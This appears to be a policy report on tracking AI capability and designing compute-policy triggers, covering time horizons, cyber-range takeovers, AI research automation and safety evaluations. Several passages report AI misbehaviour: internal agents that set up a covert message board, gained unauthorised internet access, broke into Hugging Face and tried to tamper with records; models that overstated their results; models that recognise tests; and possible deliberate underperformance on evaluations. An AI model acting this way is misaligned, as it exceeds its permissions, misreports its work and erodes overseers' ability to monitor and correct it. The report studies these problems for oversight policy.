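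The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can score most of them. Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmark. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October, which would make the delay longer.

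Other tests on less tidy work support Naam's general point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

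Companies train models most intensively on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Faster progress in programming still matters for compute policy because much AI research is programming, and so are cyberattacks. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that AI is about to transform the whole economy, but better evidence that it will soon speed up AI development.

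### Testing whether AI can break into a network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an AI model can attack without harming anyone. Testers give the model tools and a goal, such as taking control of the network, and record how far it gets without help. The model must carry out many steps in the right order and recover from its mistakes, which a quiz about hacking does not test.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a hardened network in which the designers had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a takeover was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended range until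 April.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what a thief could attempt with stolen weights and the safeguards removed, which is the case a security official has to worry about. It doesn't show that any customer can take over a real company for $168.

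This result matters much more for model testing, protection of weights and access to models than for chip controls. At the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, $168 rents one H100 for 56 hours, and no realistic limit on chips would stop somebody from spending so little. The institute's figure is not a chip rental bill, so the 56 hours are not an estimate of what the attack would need.

The range has a weakness as a long-term measure, because a model either takes over the network or doesn't. Two models now succeed every time, so testers can't use the success rate to tell whether the next one is better. They could compare costs, add defenders or build a harder network. The time the institute takes to publish also varies. It published about three months after OpenAI's September safety report on GPT-6 Astra, but within weeks of GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

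### Measuring AI research automation

Policy depends more on what AI is already doing for research teams than on what tests show it could do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that cover both, as well as whether people can still oversee the work. It recommends using several at once because each can mislead.

| Metric | What would suggest more automation or more risk | How it can mislead |
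| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on AI research tasks | Higher scores | Most tests cover software and leave out choosing what to research |
| Staff estimates of time saved | Larger savings | People can misjudge how much faster they work |
| Number of researchers | A fall | Companies may keep hiring until automation is nearly complete |
| Compute's share of research spending | A rise | Chip prices and salaries change for other reasons |
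| How compute is divided among activities | More of it running AI for internal research | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | A larger part | Staff may play it down to protect their reputations |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | More attempts, or more serious ones | Models may avoid detection |

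Another of the 14 is an experiment that compares people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. If mixed teams stop doing better than AI alone, people are no longer adding much. Such experiments take a lot of skilled researchers' time, since the company needs them to work on matched tasks.

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to Chan and colleagues' paper on intelligence explosions. The share of research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision is more useful for judging timelines than the share of code it writes, because a person may still decide what every piece of that code should do.

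That share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, but the trend is very hard to extrapolate. A straight line through those two points reaches 50% in January 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a technology spreads, reaches it in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. All three dates fall within the short scenario, but they are far enough apart to affect which measures an agency could finish in time.

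### An inside look at Anthropic, and a test from outside

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR look at internal data and interview staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The data included computing budgets, training results and scores for unreleased models. METR's main conclusion, as Mowshowitz summarises it, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on research. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone made progress at least 50% faster.

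Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep other developers from benefiting. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's result is stronger evidence than a company's own claim, but an official should treat the factor of two as an expert estimate rather than a measurement.

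Tom Davidson, a co-author of the intelligence-explosion paper, thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) points out that a doubling of speed rules out the strictest claims about compute bottlenecks. Experiments could still run short of chips later. An official therefore can't tell from the assessment whether chip limits would restrain automated research.

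In October, Epoch AI tested a different part of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which had the advantage of prior exposure to the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

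The two findings are compatible because AI can speed up a company by writing code and running experiments while people supply the main ideas. Epoch AI's test is a better guide to how close AI is to working without people, but it covers a single problem, and a leading company can spend far more on experiments. A low score on the test is therefore a reason to doubt that full automation has arrived, but only weak evidence that it is many years away.

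*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both report automation figures, but that neither has proposed a level at which it would limit the work.

### Compute, spending and power

The inputs to AI are easier to observe than its abilities, because large data centres take years to plan and build. Epoch AI keeps public databases of AI models, data centres, chip sales and AI companies. Sarma and colleagues cite Epoch's 2024 estimate that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year.

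Today's largest runs use 10²⁷ FLOP. Finishing one in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. The chips would draw around 400 megawatts before cooling and cost about $2 billion to rent. Companies that own newer chips probably pay less, but RAND's early 2026 cost range of $100 million to $1 billion now looks low for the very largest runs.

If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost of the largest training run will grow about 2.8-fold a year and pass $10 billion around the middle of 2028. A run of that size should be the best test of today's methods. If investors keep funding larger runs, an agency can therefore expect a much better answer to the dispute over scaling within two years.

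A slowdown in power contracts or chip orders would be early but ambiguous evidence that they won't, because an investment bubble can burst while the technology keeps improving. Construction data can mislead in the other direction, since a new data centre may be used only to run chatbots, not to train new models. Outsiders usually have to estimate the compute behind a closed model after its release, so the figure is months old and uncertain.

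These measurements are most relevant to training-compute thresholds, cluster registers and the limit on rented chips. For example, they help an agency judge whether a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP still covers only the leading developers. They are a poor way to find dangerous models, because a developer can improve a model with better algorithms or more inference without building more computing capacity.

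### Safety evidence, and models that recognise a test

Evidence that models are safe could justify looser rules, so its quality matters as much as the quality of capability tests. Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. In October, METR (2026) published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

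METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the conclusion will stop holding as those abilities grow. The review was published in October but concerned a judgement about July, and that gap is roughly how long the time horizon takes to double.

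Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which makes tests of their behaviour harder to interpret. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

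If testers run 1,000 trials and see no bad behaviour, they can normally be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspects it is being tested in 960 of those trials, and testers trust only the other 40, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. This may be too pessimistic, since a suspicious model won't necessarily change what it does. Testers still need more realistic tests and records from actual use, because more trials of the same kind won't fix the problem.

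Real incidents are valuable evidence. In July 2026, according to the intelligence-explosion paper, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. A count of such incidents is hard to interpret without the detection rate, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more of them. Companies can estimate that rate by telling a model to sabotage a mock research project and recording how often their monitoring catches the sabotage.

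Governments can use safety evidence to decide whether to put more duties on companies that train models above a compute threshold, and how much automated research to let companies run. If the evidence becomes bad enough, it also bears on whether to cap training.

### What only developers know

Outsiders can see the scores of released models, the construction of data centres, company accounts and some hiring. Only developers know how capable their unreleased models are, how they divide their compute, which decisions they leave to AI and most of what goes wrong internally. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress made one jump in 2026 and otherwise continued as before, but the acceleration is much harder to dispute when unreleased models are included.

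Laws don't yet close this gap. The intelligence-explosion paper finds that mandatory reporting rules either fail to cover internal use of AI for research adequately or don't specify which figures to report. Its authors suggest standard reports to governments and auditors, and perhaps inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. A useful set of duties would require each leading developer to report:

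- scores for its most capable internal model on tests that an outside body chooses
- the share of research that AI completes with only high-level supervision, using a definition common to all companies
- how it divides compute among training, experiments and running AI for internal research, and how much it spends on compute compared with staff
- which major research decisions involve AI, and what AI systems may do without approval
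- incidents in internal use, with an estimate of how many its monitoring would miss

Chan and colleagues suggest in their measurement paper that governments set up confidential reporting for several of these, including the division of compute and AI's role in major decisions, possibly as industry-wide totals. But there are only a few leading developers, so one that saw a total could subtract its own figures and learn a good deal about the others. Some totals would therefore have to stay confidential too.

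The reports should probably be quarterly. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a company could report modest abilities one January and be close to automating its research by the next. Annual audits like those the FRONTIER Act would require would still be useful for checking whether companies report their quarterly figures honestly. Auditors should also be able to give a government agency the evidence that a company redacts from the public version. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence, but knowing this is of little help to an official who has to act on the conclusion.

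To set export controls and thresholds, an agency also needs the estimates of diverted chips, of the gap between American and Chinese models, and of algorithmic efficiency. The table lists the other observables.

| Observable | Latest reading | Source | Delay | Main way it misleads | Levers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | Up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues | At least one to two weeks of testing; published only once the model is public | Real work is less tidy than the tasks | When to start slow measures; preparing a cap |
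| Cyber range | Hardest range beaten in every completed run | UK AI Security Institute | Weeks to about three months | No defenders; can't rank models that always succeed | Model testing and access |
| Share of research AI completes | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic | About a month, when the company chooses to publish | The company defines and measures it | Reporting duties; preparing a cap |
| Speed of progress inside a developer | About twice the earlier pace | METR | Weeks, with the company's permission | Public can't see most of the key evidence | Export controls; preparing a cap |
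| Inventing a training method | 15% and 2% of the human gain | Epoch AI | About three months; newer models already exist | One problem and a small budget | Preparing a cap |
| Largest training runs | About 10²⁷ FLOP | Outside estimates | Months | Leaves out inference and better algorithms | Training-compute thresholds |
| Spending and data centres | More than $300 billion a year | Company accounts, Epoch AI | Up to a quarter for accounts; construction visible well before use | Bubbles; new chips may not be for training | Registers, limits on rented chips, public spending |
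| Risk from misaligned models | Low in July 2026, mainly because abilities were limited | METR's review of Anthropic | About three months | Expires as models improve | Duties above a threshold; caps |
| Models suspecting a test | 96% of cases for one model | UK AI Security Institute | Weeks | Suspicion may not change behaviour | How much weight any safety test deserves |

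## Deciding in advance when to tighten and when to loosen

A measurement changes policy only if somebody has to act on it. To turn it into a rule, a government has to write down what level triggers action, who measures it, what must happen and by when, and who can override the rule. For example, a rule might require the Commerce Department to decide within 30 days whether to lower the limit on rented chips if two quarterly reports in a row show AI completing more than half of a leading developer's research.

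That is a reassessment trigger, because officials must decide whether to change the limit. An automatic trigger would lower the limit by a fixed amount without a new decision. It is faster and harder to lobby against, but it would also lower the limit when a reading is wrong.

### If-then commitments

Automatic triggers in AI policy mostly follow a pattern. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes it as a rule that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky calls X the "tripwire capability" and works through one example, a model that can advise someone without deep expertise on building a chemical or biological weapon. The model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months more than about a 10% chance of success.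 The developer must then make sure that determined users can't get such advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the weights.

Nobody can run that experiment for real. Testers can instead give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may still be far from it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a "buffer", so that the safeguards apply once tests suggest the tripwire is near.

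People who disagree about timelines can accept the same commitment, which helps an agency that can't settle the dates. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while sceptics expect to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky also argues that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

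In 2024 Karnofsky called the approach experimental and warned that it might not be ready if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years. It also suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. A model's ability to help build a weapon is a good candidate for an automatic trigger, but the gradual loss of chips to smugglers isn't, because no single shipment is decisive.

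### RAND's warning about trip wires

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and policy didn't change much after any of these events. The researchers think this is partly because the right trigger level is hard to specify in advance, people dispute its significance once it is reached, and the best response depends on circumstances.

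Yet they also recommend "clear reassessment triggers" and offer two: AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. The advice is consistent, because meeting either trigger would only require planners to revise their assumptions about long timelines.

The historical argument against trip wires is weaker than it looks, because nobody had attached a policy to those exams and benchmarks beforehand. The record shows only that milestones rarely change policy by themselves. The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a capability can change policy, though officials had to improvise. The difficulty of specifying levels in advance is a stronger objection, since an official who wrote a trigger in 2024 might well have chosen a benchmark that was useless by 2026.

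RAND's own triggers have this problem. If "multiweek" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, models will reach it around May 2027 if their 50%-success horizon keeps growing at the present rate from 27 hours in November. If an agency requires 80% success instead, and that horizon is a quarter as long, as in the earlier example, the date moves to about December 2027. The automation trigger also needs a definition of "substantially automated" and a decision about whether one company is enough to set it off.

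Some policies shouldn't have a trigger. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to fund research and computing infrastructure steadily, because programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart. They would tie security measures to what AI can do, and support for workers to changes in jobs and wages.

### When there may be no signal

Barnett raises a more basic problem with waiting for a trigger. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to tell whether a model could drive dangerous AI development by itself. A government may not realize it has passed a point of no return until afterwards, so Barnett advises acting early.

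Barnett does propose one trigger. If a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, the government should at least start monitoring what that developer runs on its chips. But even this might come too late, since somebody could copy the weights before the monitoring begins.

This is a strong argument for cheap measures against irreversible losses, such as chips disappearing without a record. It is less helpful for expensive measures, because "early" is too vague to set a date and an official could use the same reasoning to justify any restriction at any time. For those, an agency has to work out how early to start and how likely the danger must be to justify the cost.

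### Correcting for lead time

Suppose officials think AI will become dangerous in some way when its time horizon reaches a certain length. If they wait until then to begin a measure that takes a year, they will be a year late. They need to begin while the horizon is still short enough that it will reach the danger level just as the measure takes effect. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate grows by a factor of 2^(lead time / doubling time) while they prepare, so

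trigger level = danger level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

A danger level of 160 hours, or four working weeks, serves as an illustration, though nobody has shown that danger begins there. With a lead time of 12 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.3 times during preparation and grows about tenfold, so the trigger is about 16 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours in November, so public models have already passed it, probably in late August if growth was steady. If work starts now, a policy that takes 12 months to prepare will be ready in December 2027, about three months after models reach 160 hours.

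The answer changes a lot with the doubling time. The slower rates in the table come from METR's January 2026 data, in which horizons doubled every 196.5 days overall and every 130.8 days since 2023.

| Lead time | Trigger if horizons double every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 90 hours | 99 hours | 116 hours |
| 6 months | 50 hours | 61 hours | 84 hours |
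| 12 months | 16 hours | 23 hours | 44 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | 3.3 hours | 12 hours |

Models have already passed the 12-month trigger if horizons double in less than about 4.7 months. At the slowest rate in the table, they won't reach it until about April 2027. They have already passed the trigger for a two-year measure at all three rates.

The formula doesn't work for very slow measures. Chips that limit their own workloads would take at least five and a half years, which puts the trigger at under two seconds with the fastest doubling and about eight minutes with the slowest. No government could have used either as a warning. Officials who want such hardware have to decide on other grounds, and Barnett's advice to act before any signal seems right in this case.

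Even for a one-year measure, the formula depends on several assumptions:

- **The doubling time stays the same.** If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 12-month trigger falls from 16 hours to 11. Fithian's finding that equal multiples aren't equally hard for AI is another reason to distrust the formula over long periods.
- **The reading is current.** If a company has used a model internally for three months before anyone publishes its horizon, the real lead time is 15 months and the trigger falls to about nine hours.
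- **The danger level is right.** If the true level is 80 hours, the trigger halves as well.
- **The reading is accurate.** The 95% interval that Cotra discussed in March included the 16-hour trigger, and at today's rate its width equals about 13 months of progress.

A shorter doubling time is a real possibility. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. Such a large revision within three months is a good reason to reassess a policy, but forecasts that change this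 much would make poor automatic triggers.

An automatic trigger also depends on the quality of the test. In May, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using, so a trigger set at 16 hours would have been at the limit of what the test could reliably measure. An agency could require two readings from different models, or one reading plus another kind of evidence, such as a developer's report on how much research AI is doing.

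### When acting early is worth the cost

An agency that acts early may be responding to a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the danger arrives before a later measure would be ready. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, and H the harm that acting early would prevent. If the danger does arrive, the government will pay for the measure sooner or later, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. Acting early has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and waiting has an expected cost of p × H. Acting early is therefore worthwhile when

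p > F / (F + H)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. In the next two examples, which use invented figures, each measure costs exporters $200 million a month, and acting late on either would allow $20 billion of avoidable harm.

The first measure lowers the limit on rented chips, and BIS can raise it again after six months if the alarm was false. F is then $1.2 billion, and the break-even probability is 1.2 / 21.2, or about 6%.

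The second is a wider ban on selling chipmaking machines to China. Chinese factories switch to domestic suppliers during the ban and don't switch back, so exporters lose ten years of sales even if Washington lifts the ban within months. F is $24 billion, and the break-even probability is 24 / 44, or about 55%.

Officials can justify the reversible measure even if they think the danger is unlikely, and they don't have to decide which forecaster to believe. To justify the irreversible measure, they need to think the danger is more likely than not.

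Officials can easily overestimate H, which includes only the harm that the measure would prevent. If a lower rental limit prevented a tenth of the $20 billion in harm, its break-even probability would rise from 6% to 38%. Officials may also underestimate F, the cost of a false alarm. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can favour large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the projects that never began. If F were three times the estimate, the break-even probability for the rental limit would be 15%.

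This kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution. If H were $20 trillion, the machine ban would break even at about 0.1%. An agency that relies on such a large H should have to explain how the measure would prevent that much harm.

### Grounds for loosening

Governments tend to plan when to tighten controls and leave loosening to lobbying and trade talks, as the American chip controls show. A rule based only on AI capability would never loosen controls, because the longest time horizon on record can never fall. Officials need separate grounds for loosening, and they need to agree in advance on what evidence would meet them.

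Slower progress is the most obvious reason to loosen. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 months to 6.5, a measure that takes 12 months to put in place could wait until horizons reached 44 hours. However, if a single reading can be wrong by a factor of 2.3, a slowdown of that size would take about ten months to stand out. A test that has become too easy can also make progress appear to level off when it hasn't. METR says that small differences in its data would lead to very different predictions of where growth levels off. An agency should therefore wait for several readings, on tests still hard enough to measure further progress, before loosening.

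A control may also fail, but officials can sometimes repair it, as BIS did when it closed the loophole that let Nvidia sell chips with slower networking. If buyers get around a control and officials can't find an affordable repair, it burdens honest companies without stopping its target. Before dropping the control, officials should compare the rival's compute with what the rival would have without it. Even with smuggling and rentals on the scale that Grunewald estimates, China might have far less compute than it would if anyone could sell to it freely.

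The case for chip controls weakens as a rival becomes self-sufficient, but domestic production figures alone don't prove self-sufficiency. Unsold Chinese chips and falling prices would be better evidence, because imports would then mostly replace Chinese chips instead of adding to China's total. The few H200 orders Bessent described in November are ambiguous evidence, because Beijing may have discouraged companies from buying.

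Better defences can make a capability less dangerous. Karnofsky notes that strict enough controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis could stop people from making biological weapons even if they had expert advice. Officials could then relax some rules on models that give such advice. For cyberattacks, they could require tests showing that AI-assisted defenders reliably stop the best available attacker. A defence that only doubles the level at which AI becomes dangerous helps only briefly, because at the present rate AI makes up the difference in 3.6 months.

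Governments can also replace a blunt rule with a more precise one, such as by substituting location checks and audits for some licensing. It would be safer to run both systems together for a few months, so that officials can see whether the new one catches what the old one did.

Karnofsky discusses a more troubling ground for loosening, an "escape clause" that lets a developer abandon its commitments if a competitor without them is close to building a better model. Without such a clause, careful developers might fall behind careless ones. But the clause could remove safeguards just when competition is most dangerous. With Chinese developers four to seven months behind, an American company could argue that the condition is already met. A government that accepts such clauses should define "close" and have somebody other than the developer decide when the condition is met.

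Some ways of loosening are easier to undo than others. BIS can cancel a licence for future sales, but it can't recall chips that have already arrived. It can limit the damage from a mistake by approving small quotas and checking what happens before it approves more.

### Expiry dates, reviews and separate levels

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless officials renew it, while a rule with a scheduled review stays in force unless they change it. Expiry suits emergency measures whose drawbacks grow over time, such as a halt to training. A review is safer for measures such as a chip register, because officials could permanently lose track of chips during a gap of a few months.

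An expiry date can also tighten policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies until 9 November 2026, so the rule would have returned if officials had done nothing. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) took effect that day and moved the date to 10 January 2027. The deadline forced a decision, but it wasn't linked to any measurement of whether the restriction was still useful.

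An agency also needs different levels for starting a measure and for ending it. Otherwise, a reading that fluctuates around a single level could make the agency switch the measure on and off repeatedly, and companies would have to rewrite contracts each time.

The break-even calculation shows how far apart the levels should be. In the rental example, if each change of the rule costs companies another $600 million, the expected benefit of a change must exceed that amount. BIS should then lower the limit only when the probability of danger rises above about 8.5%, and raise it again only when the probability falls below about 2.8%.

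Keeping the lower limit for six months costs $1.2 billion. If each change cost more than that and BIS looked only six months ahead, it would never find it worthwhile to raise the limit again. Unneeded rules can stay in place for years this way. A review should therefore compare the cost of a change with the cost of keeping the rule for as long as it is likely to last.

### How fast the law can move

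The time it takes to change the law is part of the lead time.

| Instrument | Time from drafting to effect | Growth in time horizons meanwhile, at the current rate | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US interim final rule | About three months, or days if already drafted | 1.8 times | Another rule, just as quickly |
| EU delegated act | Roughly six to nine months | 3 to 6 times | Another delegated act |
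| US federal statute and the rules under it | Two years or more | At least 100 times | Another act of Congress |

The November rule on remote access took effect on publication, three days after BIS filed it, according to Morrison Foerster. But the press had been reporting the plan since August, so three months is a fairer estimate of how long the whole process took. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS tighten or loosen its controls without asking for comments first.

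The European Commission would use a delegated act to change the AI Act's compute threshold. It would first have to draft the text and consult national experts. After it adopts the act, Parliament and the EU's member governments have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

Passing a statute takes even longer. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025, and even if it becomes law this month, a final rule may not follow until the end of 2027. States can move faster, as California did in passing SB 53 about a year after the governor vetoed its predecessor.

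An agency that can issue a rule in three days can also cancel it in three days, so the next commerce secretary can remove an automatic trigger from a BIS regulation before the trigger takes effect. Congress could make the commitment stronger by writing the trigger into a statute and letting BIS adjust the details.

Agencies can also draft rules, hire inspectors and test reporting systems before they need them. If preparation cuts a measure's lead time from 12 months to six, the trigger in the earlier example rises from 16 hours to 50. Officials can then wait for better evidence, which lowers the risk of a false alarm.

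### How triggers fail

| Failure | Symptoms | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gamed measure | Scores stall just below the trigger, or one score moves while other evidence doesn't | Secret and changing tests, several kinds of evidence |
| Disputed reading | Officials argue about the method while the deadline passes | Name the tester and the method in advance |
| Trigger that nobody enforces | A reading crosses the level and officials ignore it or redefine the level | A named official, a public deadline, regular drills |
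| Temporary rule that stays | Repeated extensions without new evidence | Require fresh evidence for each renewal |

Developers usually want their models to score high, but they have a reason to want low scores if scoring above a certain level brings burdensome duties. Models could also underperform without being asked to. METR (2026) warned in February that capable models may hold back on evaluations, and it has improved its monitoring for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Testers can also look for misleadingly low scores by comparing a model's results with the work its developer trusts it to do.

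Horizon readings can differ enormously depending on the tasks and the success rate. Naam's comparison implies a horizon of about 12 minutes on real work inside OpenAI, at 80% success, while METR's latest figure is 27 hours on checkable tasks at 50%. If a trigger of "16 hours" didn't specify the tasks or the success rate, one side could claim it had been met and the other that it hadn't. ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raises METR's horizons by 28–47%, which would turn 27 hours into 35 to 40.

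A clear reading helps only if someone is responsible for responding to it. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommend in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government write emergency plans with triggers, give each agency a clear role and run regular drills. In one of their scenarios, AI already makes a company's research two to three times as fast, the next model makes it ten times as fast, and worried employees don't know whom in government to tell. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was close to the start of that scenario. A drill could show whether a call from such an employee would reach somebody with the power to act.

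Rules can stay in force long after officials have stopped checking whether they work. BIS issued its October 2022 chip controls as an "interim" rule, and the basic licence requirement still applies four years later. There may be good reasons to keep it, but officials didn't have to state them just because the rule was called "interim". An expiry date would make them do so if they could extend the rule only by publishing their evidence each time.

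## Matching policy to short, medium and long timelines

Officials can make many good decisions without knowing when very capable AI will arrive, because some measures are useful on any timeline. Sarma and colleagues call these measures "robust" and distinguish them from "timeline-contingent" ones, which make sense only if such AI arrives early or only if it arrives late.

Their robust measures for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. All four build institutions that don't depend on a particular technology, so they would stay useful if developers switched to a new kind of AI. By that standard, a staff of good testers is a slightly safer investment than a chip register, which would lose much of its value if AI stopped needing today's chips.

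Sarma and colleagues don't sort the compute levers this way, but the evidence in earlier sections suggests a rough division:

- Useful under any timeline: chip registers and audits, testing staff, power to update a training threshold, research on verification, and talks with China.
- Useful mainly if timelines are short: tighter limits on chip sales and rentals, and a cap on training that is ready to impose.
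- Useful mainly if timelines are longer: chips that report their own workloads, and wider controls on chipmaking machines.

### Should planning favour short timelines?

Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument that governments should plan for transformative AI to arrive early, because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testers and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

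One argument against restrictions is that they also do harm, such as by discouraging research, and that this harm is easier to overlook than a visible disaster with someone to blame. Another is that money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones.

Sarma and colleagues argue that security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, though they don't take a position on which timeline is right. They reason that building unneeded testing capacity does much less harm than being surprised by a dangerous model. This is convincing for testing and monitoring, but it doesn't automatically extend to a ban on chip sales, because a ban that turns out to be unnecessary leaves nothing useful behind.

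### Halting development early

The most restrictive published position comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. They argue that governments already impose strict safety rules, in nuclear power for example, to prevent dangers hundreds of times less likely than extinction would be at a 10% chance. They consider a halt the only acceptable response because nobody could correct a mistake with superintelligence afterwards.

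Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could come soon, and cite experts whose median dates for automating AI research run from 2028 to 2033. But their argument depends on the claim that developers aren't on track to make such systems safe, not on a particular year. As evidence, they point out that users can still get today's models to break their safety rules, and that models lie and exploit loopholes despite developers' efforts to stop them. These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but not how likely those methods are to fail on later systems, which is what the 10% figure is about.

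The ban would end when researchers could build superintelligence safely, so progress on safety is the evidence most likely to change its advocates' minds. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive later would weaken the case for halting now, because governments would have more time to prepare and a halt would delay the benefits of AI for longer, but it would not be enough to change their minds. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the political will doesn't exist today, so they include a staged route to the full agreement.

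### Building powers now and restricting later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend very freely on the ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock assume a real possibility that AI will bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years. They also assume that competent institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for clear danger will start too late.

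For compute policy, this means reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection and better security for model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule BIS proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would let an agency define which models a law covers, because statutes go out of date. California's vetoed SB 1047, which the legislature passed in summer 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

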